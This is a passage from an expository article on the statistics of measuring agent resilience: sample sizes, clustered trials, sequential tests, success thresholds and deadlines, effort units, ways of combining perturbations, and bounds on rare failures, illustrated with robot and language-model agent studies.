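Few robot experiments run nearly that many trials. Snyder and colleagues put the usual number at 10 to 60 per setting, and *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 20 to 30. With 25 trials, the Wilson interval around 50% runs from 32% to 68%. Snyder and colleagues had two robot-control models try to put a carrot on a plate 100 times each. One succeeded 76 times and the other 68, and they could not tell which was better with any of the statistical tests they tried. They estimate that telling them apart would take about 500 trials per model if those were the true rates, and the formula gives 490. Leaf and colleagues don't report the number of trials in each cell or any interval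 for their groups of robots, so a reader cannot tell which of the smaller differences are real.

For language-model agents, researchers often count passes through a whole benchmark instead of single trials. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that an agent's score typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. Detecting a two-point improvement then takes about 9 passes per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These counts only account for the agent's inconsistency on the same tasks, so a different set of tasks might still have favoured the other agent.

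### When trials come in groups

Repeated attempts at one task tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than attempts at different tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the variation between tasks from the agent's inconsistency within a task. If there are K tasks with m trials each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Km},$$

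where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance within them. Extra trials per task shrink only the second term. *SpatialBench* (2025), which gives biology data to language-model agents, handles this simply. Each agent attempts 146 problems three times, and the researchers average the three attempts first and then treat the 146 averages as the sample. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, do the same with perturbed versions of a task, such as paraphrases of its instructions. Ten paraphrases of one request are not ten independent requests.

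A convenient way to express the loss is the effective number of trials. If N trials come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same group, they carry as much information about the average as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In one experiment by Snyder and colleagues, a robot folded a towel 50 times from five starting arrangements, ten times each. That is a fair test for those five arrangements. As evidence about towels in general, with ρ = 0.1, the 50 trials would be worth 26.

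### One trained policy, or the method that trained it

This matters most for learned agents, because an experiment can test either one trained controller or the method that trained it. A company about to install one trained controller can freeze it, run n trials and use the intervals above. A researcher who says that a training method produces resilient controllers has to train several, because the claim covers controllers that nobody has trained yet. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares the method to a subspecies of rat and each trained agent to one rat. Putting a single rat through a maze a hundred times would not be enough to describe the subspecies.

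Suppose the researcher trains five controllers and gives each 100 trials, and outcomes within a training run have a correlation of ρ = 0.1. The 500 trials then give as much information as 500/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 46, independent trials. At an average success rate of 80%, even this small correlation means that the controllers' true success rates differ with a standard deviation of nearly 13 points. Treating all 500 trials as independent would give a 95% margin of error of ±3.5 points, while using the effective number gives ±12. The margin should be about ±16, because five controllers give only an uncertain estimate of the spread between them, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.78 (from Student's t-distribution).

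Running more trials per controller barely helps. Ten times as many, 5,000 in all, would be equivalent to 50 independent trials. Training 50 controllers and running 10 trials on each would be equivalent to 263, with the same total of 500 trials, but training often takes more resources than running the trials.

That expense explains why researchers long used so few runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that 3 to 10 training runs were usual. They ran each of five methods 100 times on a set of 26 Atari games and then drew smaller samples from those runs. Median scores needed 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be enough. Since few laboratories could afford that many, Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting a bootstrap interval, which is calculated by repeatedly sampling the existing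 runs with replacement and measuring how much the result changes. The same method works for a success curve, provided that each draw takes a whole training run with all its trials. The bootstrap can't add variety missing from the data, though, and with three runs the intervals were too narrow.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the scores before averaging. This is a poor choice for resilience on a single task. If 4 of 20 trained controllers never reach the goal and the other 16 reach it 90% of the time, the mean is 72% but the interquartile mean is 90%. Patterson and colleagues make the same objection, having found that a few trained agents failed catastrophically in nearly every environment where they tested DQN, a well-known learning method. In one environment about 5% of the agents failed, and at that rate ten training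 runs would include no such failure about 60% of the time. They consider five runs too few in almost all cases and warn that even 30 may not be enough when the results are very uneven.

*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) measured how much performance varied between training runs on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 runs per task. Many of the distributions were lopsided or had two peaks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the runs using the PPO method failed, yet these runs fell outside one standard deviation of the mean. Someone who did only five runs would have seen no failures about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

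Tanaka and Mahmood also point out that a confidence interval is the wrong tool for describing this spread. It shows how precisely the researcher knows the average, so it shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate, even though good and bad controllers still differ as much as before. Plotting one success curve per training run, with the average on top, shows the spread as well as the average.

### Stopping early

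The intervals and sample sizes above assume that the number of trials is fixed in advance. Stopping once the results look clear saves time when each trial takes an hour, but it makes false positives more likely. If two algorithms are equally good and the experimenter tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, the chance of declaring a winner at some point is about 19%. Adding more trials because the first result was nearly significant also makes a false positive more likely.

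Sequential tests are designed for experimenters who check the results before all the trials are finished. Snyder and colleagues propose one called STEP, in which the experimenter sets a maximum number of trials and a total false-positive rate, such as 5%. The test divides that 5% equally over the trials. After each pair of trials, the experimenter uses the test to decide either that one algorithm is better or that more trials are needed. In simulations, STEP's false-positive rate stayed within the 5% limit, whereas repeating an ordinary test after every trial exceeded it.

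The towel-folding experiment compared an early and a late version of the same controller, which succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. STEP would have needed only 19 trials of each version with a maximum of 50, and 23 with a maximum of 500, so setting a high maximum added few trials. A high maximum does not guarantee a decision when the success rates are close, and the carrot experiment was still undecided after 100 trials each. Like the other methods, STEP assumes that trials are independent.

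STEP says which algorithm is better, not by how much. Stopping after 19 trials leaves a very rough success curve, and the observed gap will tend to be too large, because a lucky run of results is one reason for stopping. To watch an estimate as it develops, the experimenter needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value, at every n at once, with a stated probability. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple one. After n trials the margin is

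$$b_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}},\qquad \delta_n=\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2n^2},$$

where δ is the total error allowed. Because the δₙ add up to δ, the experimenter can stop whenever the lower end passes θ and call the agent resilient, or whenever the upper end falls below θ and call it not resilient. The price is high. With δ = 0.05, the margin for power at one deadline is 19 points after 200 trials, while the Wilson interval for a fixed 200 is at most 7 points either way. Tighter constructions exist, but all of them pay something for the freedom to stop.

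Newer work saves trials by using more information from each one. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extends sequential testing to partial credit, such as the share of a task completed, and reports up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed batch. Badithela and colleagues build on this to rank several controllers, giving more trials to those that are hard to tell apart. However, average partial credit measures something different from the success curve. A robot that gets most of the way to the dock in every trial may have a higher average than one that arrives half the time, even though it never arrives and so has zero power.

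## Choosing the success threshold, the time limit and the unit of effort

The choice of threshold or deadline can determine which algorithm ranks higher, as it did in the maze, even when the experimenter knows both success curves exactly.

In this invented example, two algorithms each have a limit of 1,000 steps. Algorithm A has succeeded in 50% of its trials by step 100 and in 60% by step 200, and then stops improving. Algorithm B reaches 50% at step 400 and 80% at step 700. To keep the arithmetic simple, both success rates change only at these steps.

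| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at θ = 50% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Efficiency at θ = 80% | 0 | 0.3 |
| Power at step 300 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Power at step 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

B has higher efficiency than A at thresholds above 60% and up to 80%, and higher power at every deadline from step 700 on. It is never ahead at lower thresholds or earlier deadlines. A's speed doesn't help someone who needs 80% success, and B is no use when an answer is needed within 300 steps.

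### What the time limit changes

The time limit matters less for rankings. Leaf and colleagues point out that, at a fixed threshold, the order of two algorithms depends only on which has the smaller t_sat. Extending the limit can therefore separate tied algorithms, but it cannot reverse their order. With θ = 80% and a limit of 500 steps, A and B both score zero because neither reaches the threshold in time. A limit of 1,000 steps puts B ahead, and extending it further will not change that. This assumes that the agents behave the same way whatever the limit, but an agent that is given the limit may pace itself differently.

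As the loading-dock example showed, efficiency depends on the time limit, so values from studies with different limits can't be compared directly. If t_sat is 4,000 steps, efficiency is 0.84 with a limit of 25,000 steps and 0.44 with a limit of 7,200. Both limits appear in the robot-group study by Leaf and colleagues, who ran trials for up to 25,000 steps but measured power at 7,200. They chose that deadline subjectively, as they did their θ of 50%. A reader who knows the limit, Tmax, can recover t_sat as Tmax × (1 − efficiency), unless the efficiency is zero.

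### How far a threshold can move an estimate

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take human experts, and fits a curve to each AI agent's chance of success as the tasks get longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. In February 2026, the estimated horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, so raising the threshold made the horizon almost 14 times shorter.

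The 50% figure was itself uncertain. According to METR (2026), correcting a modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) then estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Horizons have grown since, and in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, a figure that needs to be stated with its success threshold.

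METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. A success curve has the same problem when the success threshold θ is close to 1. With θ = 0.99 and 100 trials, two faulty trials are enough to put a perfect agent below the threshold.

### Fixing the numbers before the trials

The threshold should come from what a failure costs. Say that a delivery by the loading-dock robot is worth $50, a failed delivery costs $150 because a truck leaves half empty, and a human driver who never fails would bring in $20 after wages. Sending the robot is at least as good as sending the driver if

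$$50p - 150(1-p) \ge 20,$$

which means p ≥ 0.85. If a failure cost only $10, the same calculation would give p ≥ 0.5. The costs will usually be rough guesses, but they can at least show whether a threshold of 50% is absurd.

The deadline should be the time when the result loses its value. If the truck leaves at minute 60, that is the deadline. If one truck leaves at minute 30 and another at minute 60, it makes sense to report power at both times.

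The baseline curve is a check on these choices. If it levels off at 0.9, a threshold of 0.95 gives an efficiency of zero with and without the perturbation, so efficiency can't show the perturbation's effect. Lowering θ to 0.8 makes the effect visible. But if the job requires 95% success, the agent isn't good enough for it even undisturbed, and the report should state that first. A Tmax based on the baseline alone may also be too short, because the perturbation can delay success. Closing the corridor delayed the robot's eighth arrival from minute 18 to minute 47, so a limit of 30 minutes, though generous for the baseline, would have given only an efficiency of zero.

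A baseline can also replace the fixed threshold. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing AI models with the reliability that humans achieve at each task length, instead of requiring the same success rate on short and long tasks. The objection is that the human participants had weak incentives to finish the long tasks, so their reliability may be too low a standard. Using an agent's own baseline has a similar drawback, since an agent with a poor baseline gets an easy target.

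Choosing θ or the deadline after seeing the curves is a mistake, even when the experimenter means well. Suppose two equally good algorithms are run for 50 trials each, and both curves eventually reach 1. If the deadline is fixed in advance at a point where each algorithm has a true success probability of 50%, chance produces a gap of 20 percentage points or more in about 6% of experiments. But a gap that large appears somewhere along the two curves in about 27% of experiments, so an experimenter who looks for the deadline that "best separates" the algorithms will often find a gap that is due only to chance. Experimenters can avoid this by writing down θ, the deadline and Tmax before the first real trial. They should also publish the time of every success, so that readers with different needs can take their own readings from the curves.

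The experimenter also has to decide when the clock starts. When the corridor closed at 40% of each robot's route, it closed at minute 8 for the fast robot and minute 16 for the slow one. Suppose they then arrive at minutes 28 and 32. The fast robot finishes four minutes sooner if we count from the start of the run, but it takes 20 minutes from the closure, while the slow one takes 16. The definition of the success curve counts from the start, which is right for a customer waiting for parts. Counting from the closure is useful to a designer who wants to improve the response to a closed corridor, but the baseline must then be timed from when an undisturbed robot passes the 40% point.

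### A summary over every threshold and deadline

An experimenter with no good reason to prefer one threshold or deadline can average over all of them. If the success curve never falls, averaging over thresholds gives the same number as averaging over deadlines.

At a given θ, the curve is at or above θ from t_sat until Tmax. Efficiency is therefore the share of the time limit during which p(t) ≥ θ. Averaging it over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

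$$\int_0^1 \text{efficiency}(\theta)\,d\theta=\frac{1}{T_{\max}}\int_0^{T_{\max}}\!\!\int_0^1 \mathbf 1[p(t)\ge\theta]\,d\theta\,dt=\frac{1}{T_{\max}}\int_0^{T_{\max}}p(t)\,dt.$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. The inner integral is p(t), because the thresholds that the curve has reached by time t are exactly those from 0 to p(t). Power at deadline t is also p(t), so the right-hand side is the average power over all deadlines. On a graph it is the area under the curve divided by Tmax. Averaging efficiency adds up that area in horizontal strips, and averaging power adds it up in vertical ones. (If the curve can fall, the two averages still agree with each other, but they equal the area under the highest value reached so far, which is larger.)

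This number can be calculated without drawing the curve, by taking the mean score over all trials. Each successful trial scores the share of the time limit still left, and each failure scores zero. The loading-dock robot's mean is 0.67 in the baseline and 0.41 with the corridor closed. Because the number is a plain average over trials, its margin of error stays reasonable even when the curve is flat near θ and efficiency is hardly measurable.

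The area can also hide how often an agent fails. Its scoring rule reduces the value of a success by the same amount with every step, until it reaches zero at Tmax, and scores a failure the same as a success at the last moment. Few real jobs fit these assumptions. A gets 0.53 and B gets 0.39, although A fails twice as often. An agent that always succeeds exactly halfway through the limit gets 0.5, and so does one that succeeds instantly in half its trials and never in the others.

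Using the area still requires a choice of Tmax. With a limit of 2,000 steps, A gets 0.565 and B gets 0.595, and the order switches at a limit of 1,700. Although the area avoids θ and the deadline, it is more sensitive to the time limit than efficiency at a fixed threshold, where a longer limit can't reverse the ranking. The area is useful as an extra figure, but it is a poor substitute for a justifiable threshold.

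People who benchmark optimisation software often report expected running time instead, which is the total time spent in all trials, including failures, divided by the number of successes. It estimates how long an operator would wait for a success if they restarted after every failed trial. Per 100 trials, A uses 47,000 steps for 60 successes and B uses 61,000 for 80, so their expected running times are 783 and 763 steps. This measure needs no threshold, but it again depends heavily on the time limit. If the operator stops each trial of A after step 100, A uses 10,000 steps for 50 successes, and its expected running time falls to 200 steps.

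The figure of 200 steps holds only if the agent can restart and a restart gives it a fresh chance. A vehicle stuck in sand can't go back to the start of its journey. Some failures would also happen again after a restart. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where restarting helps.

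Performance profiles, another tool from software benchmarking, prevent long tasks from dominating a comparison. On each task, the researcher divides every algorithm's time by the fastest algorithm's time, then plots for each algorithm the share of tasks on which this ratio is at or below a given value. The curve's height at a ratio of 1 is the share of tasks on which the algorithm was fastest, and its height at the far right is the share it solved at all. The drawback is that an algorithm's curve depends on which others it is compared with. If robot X is fastest on two of three tasks and robot Y on the third, X's curve starts at 2/3 and Y's at 1/3. Adding a robot that beats both of them on X's two tasks lowers X's starting point to zero and leaves Y's at 1/3, though X's and Y's times haven't changed.

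### Steps, seconds, energy, tokens or money

The horizontal axis of a success curve can show time or any other quantity that never decreases during a trial. Tmax is the limit on that quantity for each trial.

Step counts are easy to reproduce on any computer, but they leave out the time an agent spends computing. A planner that computes for five minutes before each move can have the same step count as one that reacts instantly. Seconds include computing time and measure how long a user waits, but they depend on the hardware. METR doesn't report exactly how long AI agents take on its tasks, because the time varies greatly with the company running the model and the agent's setup.

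Measuring effort in energy instead of time can reverse the ranking of two robots. If the closed door opens after 20 minutes, the robot that takes the 15-minute detour arrives sooner, but the robot that waits uses hardly any charge. The detour is better in a warehouse with a charger at every dock, but it may not be for a rover far from base.

For language-model agents, effort can be measured in tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), whose number doesn't depend on the hardware. Tokens are a rough unit for comparing models, because models split text differently and a token from a large model usually takes more computing than one from a small model. Money puts tokens, electricity and staff time on one scale, but prices change, so a result in dollars needs a date and the quantities behind it. Recording several units in every trial is easy, but the experimenter should still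 name the main one beforehand, for the same reason as with θ.

A budget can also be large enough in one unit and too small in another. METR gives its agents both a token limit and a time limit, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. If many trials end because the agent ran out of tokens, a low success rate partly reflects the token limit.

The human time behind METR's horizons measures a task's difficulty, not the agent's effort, and it does so unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The human times also come mostly from successful attempts. When *Robustness check of METR's time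 horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed human attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

### Household robots and the cost of recovery

All these units measure an agent's total effort, without separating out the effort of recovering from a disturbance. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System*, from August 2026, includes a measure of recovery effort. The researchers tested ten methods of controlling a simulated household robot on 400 tasks, including finding, handling and carrying objects. They perturbed the physical surroundings, the state of objects and the instructions.

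Their recovery cost covers the stretch from step t_d, when the robot first departs from its normal course, to step t_r, when it is back to acceptable progress:

$$C_{\text{rec}}=\frac{1}{W^*}\sum_{t=t_d}^{t_r}\frac{\Delta\tau_t}{\tau^*_t}\,g_t .$$

Here Δτ/τ* is a step's duration relative to the normal time at that stage of the task, and W* is the work that would normally have remained at t_d. The factor g combines excess thinking, excess movement and excess "state debt", which includes lost progress and added risk. A below-normal amount of any of these counts as zero excess. In an invented example, ten steps of normal length with g = 2 total 4 if five units of work remained, but 20 if only one did. The same detour therefore counts five times as much here near the end of the task, which matters when perturbations arrive at different times.

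The second measure, instability, is the largest change in how much the robot's progress fluctuates, relative to the size of the perturbation. The third, stress capacity, is the highest severity, from 0 to 1, at which the robot still performs acceptably.

| Method | Success | Recovery cost | Instability | Stress capacity | Simulated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 57.0% | 38.5 | 0.283 | 0.78 | 4,682 |
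| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 | 4,390 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 | 4,846 |
| SMART-LLM | 55.7% | 28.2 | 0.339 | 0.40 | 5,085 |
| Plain comparison method | 53.0% | 25.0 | 0.200 | 0.79 | 3,671 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 | 3,670 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 | 3,084 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 | 3,374 |
| CLARE | 28.4% | 21.6 | 0.344 | 0.72 | 4,249 |
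| CycleVLA | 22.2% | 35.5 | 0.400 | 0.72 | 4,688 |

The margins of error on the success rates are about three to five points, so the top five methods are hard to tell apart by success alone. They can be distinguished by recovery cost, which was 4.8 times as high for Reflexion as for CoPAL. But CoPAL took about 10% more simulated steps, so an experimenter who measured effort in steps would have judged Reflexion more efficient.

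A low recovery cost isn't a good sign by itself. ReAct has the lowest and fails on more than 60% of tasks, perhaps because it gives up where other methods keep trying. Robots also have to recover from their own mistakes, so the cost averaged 11.6 even in undisturbed episodes, compared with 36.3 in perturbed ones.

Stress capacity is the hardest of the three to interpret. CycleVLA has a higher capacity than SMART-LLM (0.72 versus 0.40), even though it succeeds on fewer tasks (22% versus 56%). Capacity therefore isn't the severity up to which a robot usually finishes its job.

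The definition of capacity explains some of this. At each severity, the researchers calculate five ratios, for task progress, completed parts of the task, recovery cost, instability and broken safety constraints. Each ratio compares the robot's result with a separate threshold, and a ratio below 1 means the robot missed that threshold. They take each result at a chosen quantile of the episodes, average the K lowest ratios, and call the performance acceptable if the average is at least 1. If K = 2 and the two lowest ratios are 0.6 and 1.5, the average is 1.05, so the robot passes despite missing one threshold badly. Capacity is the highest severity at which the robot passes, even if it failed at a lower one.

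That makes eight choices: five thresholds, a quantile, a value of K and a scale of severity. Power and efficiency together require three. Changing any of the eight could change how the methods rank.

The results also depend on a language model that judges each robot's progress, its efficiency and whether its actions make sense. The researchers calculate instability from rewards that depend on these judgments. Instability is one of the five ratios used to calculate stress capacity, so the judge affects that measure too. Recovery cost comes from system logs, so the 4.8-fold gap probably doesn't depend on the judge. It would be sensible to recalculate the other two measures with a different judge and see whether the methods rank in the same order.

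For someone choosing a measure, perhaps the study's most useful results come from tuning a robot controller to improve each one. Tuning for recovery reduced the recovery measure, where lower is better, from 59.1 to 33.7, but the completion score fell from 0.887 to 0.819. Tuning for stability improved the overall instability figure by only 0.24%, and completion fell from 0.903 to 0.750. Tuning for high stress raised completion from 0.833 to 0.917 but nearly tripled the recovery measure, from 36.7 to 99.6. A designer who cares about effort can avoid most of these extra choices by plotting success against total tokens or total distance driven, with a budget in place of the deadline. Comparing that plot with the baseline would give the extra effort that the perturbation caused, though it would not isolate the effort spent on recovery. A robot that gave up early would get no credit for using little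 effort.

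## Combining results from several perturbations

A full experiment produces one success curve per cell, often dozens, but most readers only want to know which algorithm to use. The experimenter can report every perturbation separately, average over them with stated weights, take the worst case, or plot success against severity. "Average efficiency" had two meanings in the maze example, so the examples here combine power at a fixed deadline.

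### Which decision each summary serves

Here are two invented algorithms for the loading-dock robot, with their true power at 60 minutes:

| | Corridor closed | Camera failed |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm C | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Algorithm D | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A designer who wants to improve C needs the separate results, because they indicate that the camera is its weak part. A company that makes thousands of deliveries and can absorb a failed one cares about the average. The worst case suits a buyer who doesn't know which disturbance to expect, or who faces an opponent that can choose it. D does much better by that measure, with 0.75 against 0.50.

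A plot of success against severity helps an operator decide whether conditions are good enough to send a robot out. It needs a severity scale, so it usually covers only one kind of perturbation. Reducing the plot to one number, such as stress capacity, discards most of the information the operator would use.

The separate results belong in every report. Readers can calculate an average or a worst case from them, but can't recover them from either.

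### Where the weights come from

If closed corridors make up a share w of the disturbances, C's average power is 0.9w + 0.5(1 − w), while D's is 0.75 whatever w is. With equal weights, C gets 0.70 and D is ahead. If four disturbances in five are closed corridors, C gets 0.82 and is ahead. The order switches at w = 0.625. An experimenter who doesn't know w can publish this threshold, and readers then only need to know whether w is above or below it in their own setting. If one algorithm were ahead under both perturbations, it would be ahead with any weights.

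The best source of weights is a record of how often each disturbance happens in use, but experts can estimate the frequencies if there are no records. Reliability engineers call the distribution of demands on a system its operational profile. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that language-model agents have no fixed profile, because they may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. Any weights for such an agent are partly a guess, so it makes sense to try several sets of them.

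Frequency alone is not enough if some failures are worse than others. Suppose closed corridors still make up four in five disturbances, but a failure with a dead camera is ten times as bad as one at a closed corridor. If a failure at a closed corridor counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss per disturbed run is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.08 for C and 0.70 for D, so D is ahead again.

Equal weights are also a choice, and the weight each kind of failure gets depends on how the experimenter divides the list. In a list of two perturbations, splitting "camera failed" into "left camera failed" and "right camera failed" raises the total weight of camera failures from a half to two thirds. If the average is meant to describe everyday operation, undisturbed runs need a weight too. A disturbance that affects 1% of runs can change such an average by at most one percentage point, so the average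 mostly measures undisturbed performance.

### Why the lowest estimate is too low

The worst case in the maze was exact, but in most experiments the success rates are estimates, and the lowest estimate is often too low by chance. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 70% under each of 12 perturbations, and the experimenter runs 25 trials of each. The estimates have a standard deviation of about 9 points, so the lowest of the 12 will usually be well below the true worst case of 70%.

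With m equally hard perturbations and n trials of each, the lowest observed rate averages

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x=1}^{n} P(S\ge x)^m,$$

where S is the number of successes under one perturbation. For a true rate of 70% and 25 trials of each, this gives:

| Perturbations tested | 1 | 3 | 12 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the lowest observed rate | 70% | 62% | 55% | 49% |

The agent therefore looks worse the more perturbations the experimenter tries. If the threshold θ is 0.6, the agent is resilient to all 12 perturbations, yet at least one estimate would fall below the threshold in about 71% of experiments. Running 100 trials of each perturbation raises the average lowest estimate to about 62%. The error is small if one perturbation is far worse than the rest, because the lowest estimate is then nearly always the one for that perturbation.

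The usual remedy is to split the trials, using one half to find the perturbation with the lowest success rate and the other half to estimate that rate. The bad luck that made the perturbation look worst doesn't affect the second half, so in this example the new estimate averages 70%. However, it is based on only 12 or 13 trials. A better use of the same 300 trials is to run 12 trials of each perturbation and then the remaining 156 on the one that looks worst, which reduces the standard error from about 13 points to under 4.

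Splitting the trials can also make the worst case look too good, because the perturbation chosen from the first half may not be the worst one. If the true rate is 60% under one perturbation and 70% under each of the other 11, a choice based on 12 trials of each is correct only about 23% of the time. The final estimate then averages about 68%, which is 8 points too high.

For a safety claim, a more cautious method is to calculate a one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for every perturbation and report the lowest. This needs no correction for the number of perturbations, because the reported limit can exceed the true worst case only if the limit for the truly worst perturbation is too high, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, the result will often be far too pessimistic.

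### Failures too rare to appear

If an agent doesn't fail in n independent trials, its true failure probability q may still be above zero. The upper 95% limit is the largest q that would give a perfect record at least 5% of the time:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A hundred trials without a failure therefore put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing by trials alone that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years.

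Search methods find failures much faster, but they don't show how often failures will happen in use. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* treats finding any failure, finding the most likely one and estimating the probability of failure as three separate goals. Importance sampling makes the results of a search useful for the third. The experimenter deliberately oversamples the dangerous conditions, then corrects for having done so:

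$$\hat q=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\text{probability of condition } i \text{ in use}}{\text{probability of condition } i \text{ in the test}}.$$

Here N is the number of trials, and ℓ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

Suppose 1% of a robot's runs take place on a wet floor, where it fails 20% of the time, and it never fails on a dry floor. Its true failure rate is then 0.2%. In 1,000 ordinary trials, the experimenter expects two failures and has a 14% chance of seeing none. If the experimenter instead runs half of the 1,000 trials on a wet floor and draws the other half from ordinary conditions, about 505 trials are wet and about 101 fail. Weighting each failure by 0.01/0.505 ≈ 0.02 gives an estimate of about 0.2% again. The standard error is 0.02 percentage points instead of 0.14, and the experimenter would need more than 50 times as many ordinary trials to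 match it.

The ordinary half of the trials can reveal dangers that the search missed. If the robot did fail on a dry floor, that failure would count with a weight of 2. An experimenter who tested only wet floors would never see it. The method also relies on the figure of 1% for wet runs being correct. If the true figure is 2%, the failure rate is 0.4%, and running more trials would not reveal the mistake.

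Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, combine the search and the estimate. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes their method in three stages: find, target and certify. They first fit a statistical model to the results of simulated trials to find a region where failures are likely. Then they sample heavily from that region, mix in ordinary draws, and calculate an upper limit on the failure probability:

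$$\hat q+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,w_{\max}.$$

V̂ is the variance of the weighted results, β is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, and w_max is the largest possible weight. In a test on a simulated car that must brake behind another, the gap between the limit and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with about 1/√N for ordinary counting.

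That advantage only appears in large experiments. In the wet-floor example with 1,000 trials and β = 0.05, the last term alone adds 1.7 percentage points, so importance sampling guarantees a limit of about 2%, while ordinary sampling with two failures gives about 0.6%. Importance sampling gives the lower limit only from around 100,000 trials, which is feasible in a simulator but rarely with real robots. Dietrich and colleagues draw the car's start conditions uniformly from the set they want to certify, so their figure may differ from the failure rate in real traffic.

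### Repetition, rewording and tool faults on one surface

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, plots the success of language-model agents over three variables at once:

$$R(k,\varepsilon,\lambda).$$

R is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task, averaged over tasks. The variable ε measures how heavily the experimenter rewords the request. At ε = 0.1, the changes include synonyms and reordered details, and ε = 0.2 adds irrelevant information, paraphrases and corrections partway through. The variable λ sets how often the agent's tools fail.

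Repeating tasks distinguishes agents that have the same average success rate. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a probability of 0.81 of succeeding twice in a row and 0.43 of succeeding eight times in a row. For an agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, R stays at 0.9 for any k.

Gupta used 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and a program checked the final state of each task's data. The experiment compared ReAct, an agent design that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with Reflexion, which also reviews its own failures. Both designs ran on two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Each design attempted each task twice at every combination of three rewording levels and two fault levels, for a total of 480 runs per model.

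With Gemini, success fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) without rewording to 88.1% (141 of 160) at ε = 0.2. ReAct fell from 97.5% to 90.0% and Reflexion from 96.3% to 86.3%. Gupta concludes that the simpler design, ReAct, is more robust under stress, but at ε = 0.2 it had only three more successes than Reflexion, with 80 runs each. Gupta reports the same drops for tool faults as for rewording, 7.5 points for ReAct and 10.0 for Reflexion, so one pair may be a mislabelled copy of the other.

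A separate experiment tested types of fault, with 80 runs each:

| Fault | Successful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | 79 | 98.75% |
| Incomplete responses | 78 | 97.5% |
| Mixture | 77 | 96.25% |
| Refusals for calling too often | 75 | 93.75% |

Gupta calls the last type the most harmful and suggests that variety may help agents adapt, because they did better with the mixture. But the difference is two runs, and the mixture's rate is close to the 96.7% average of the other three, which leaves little for adaptation to explain.

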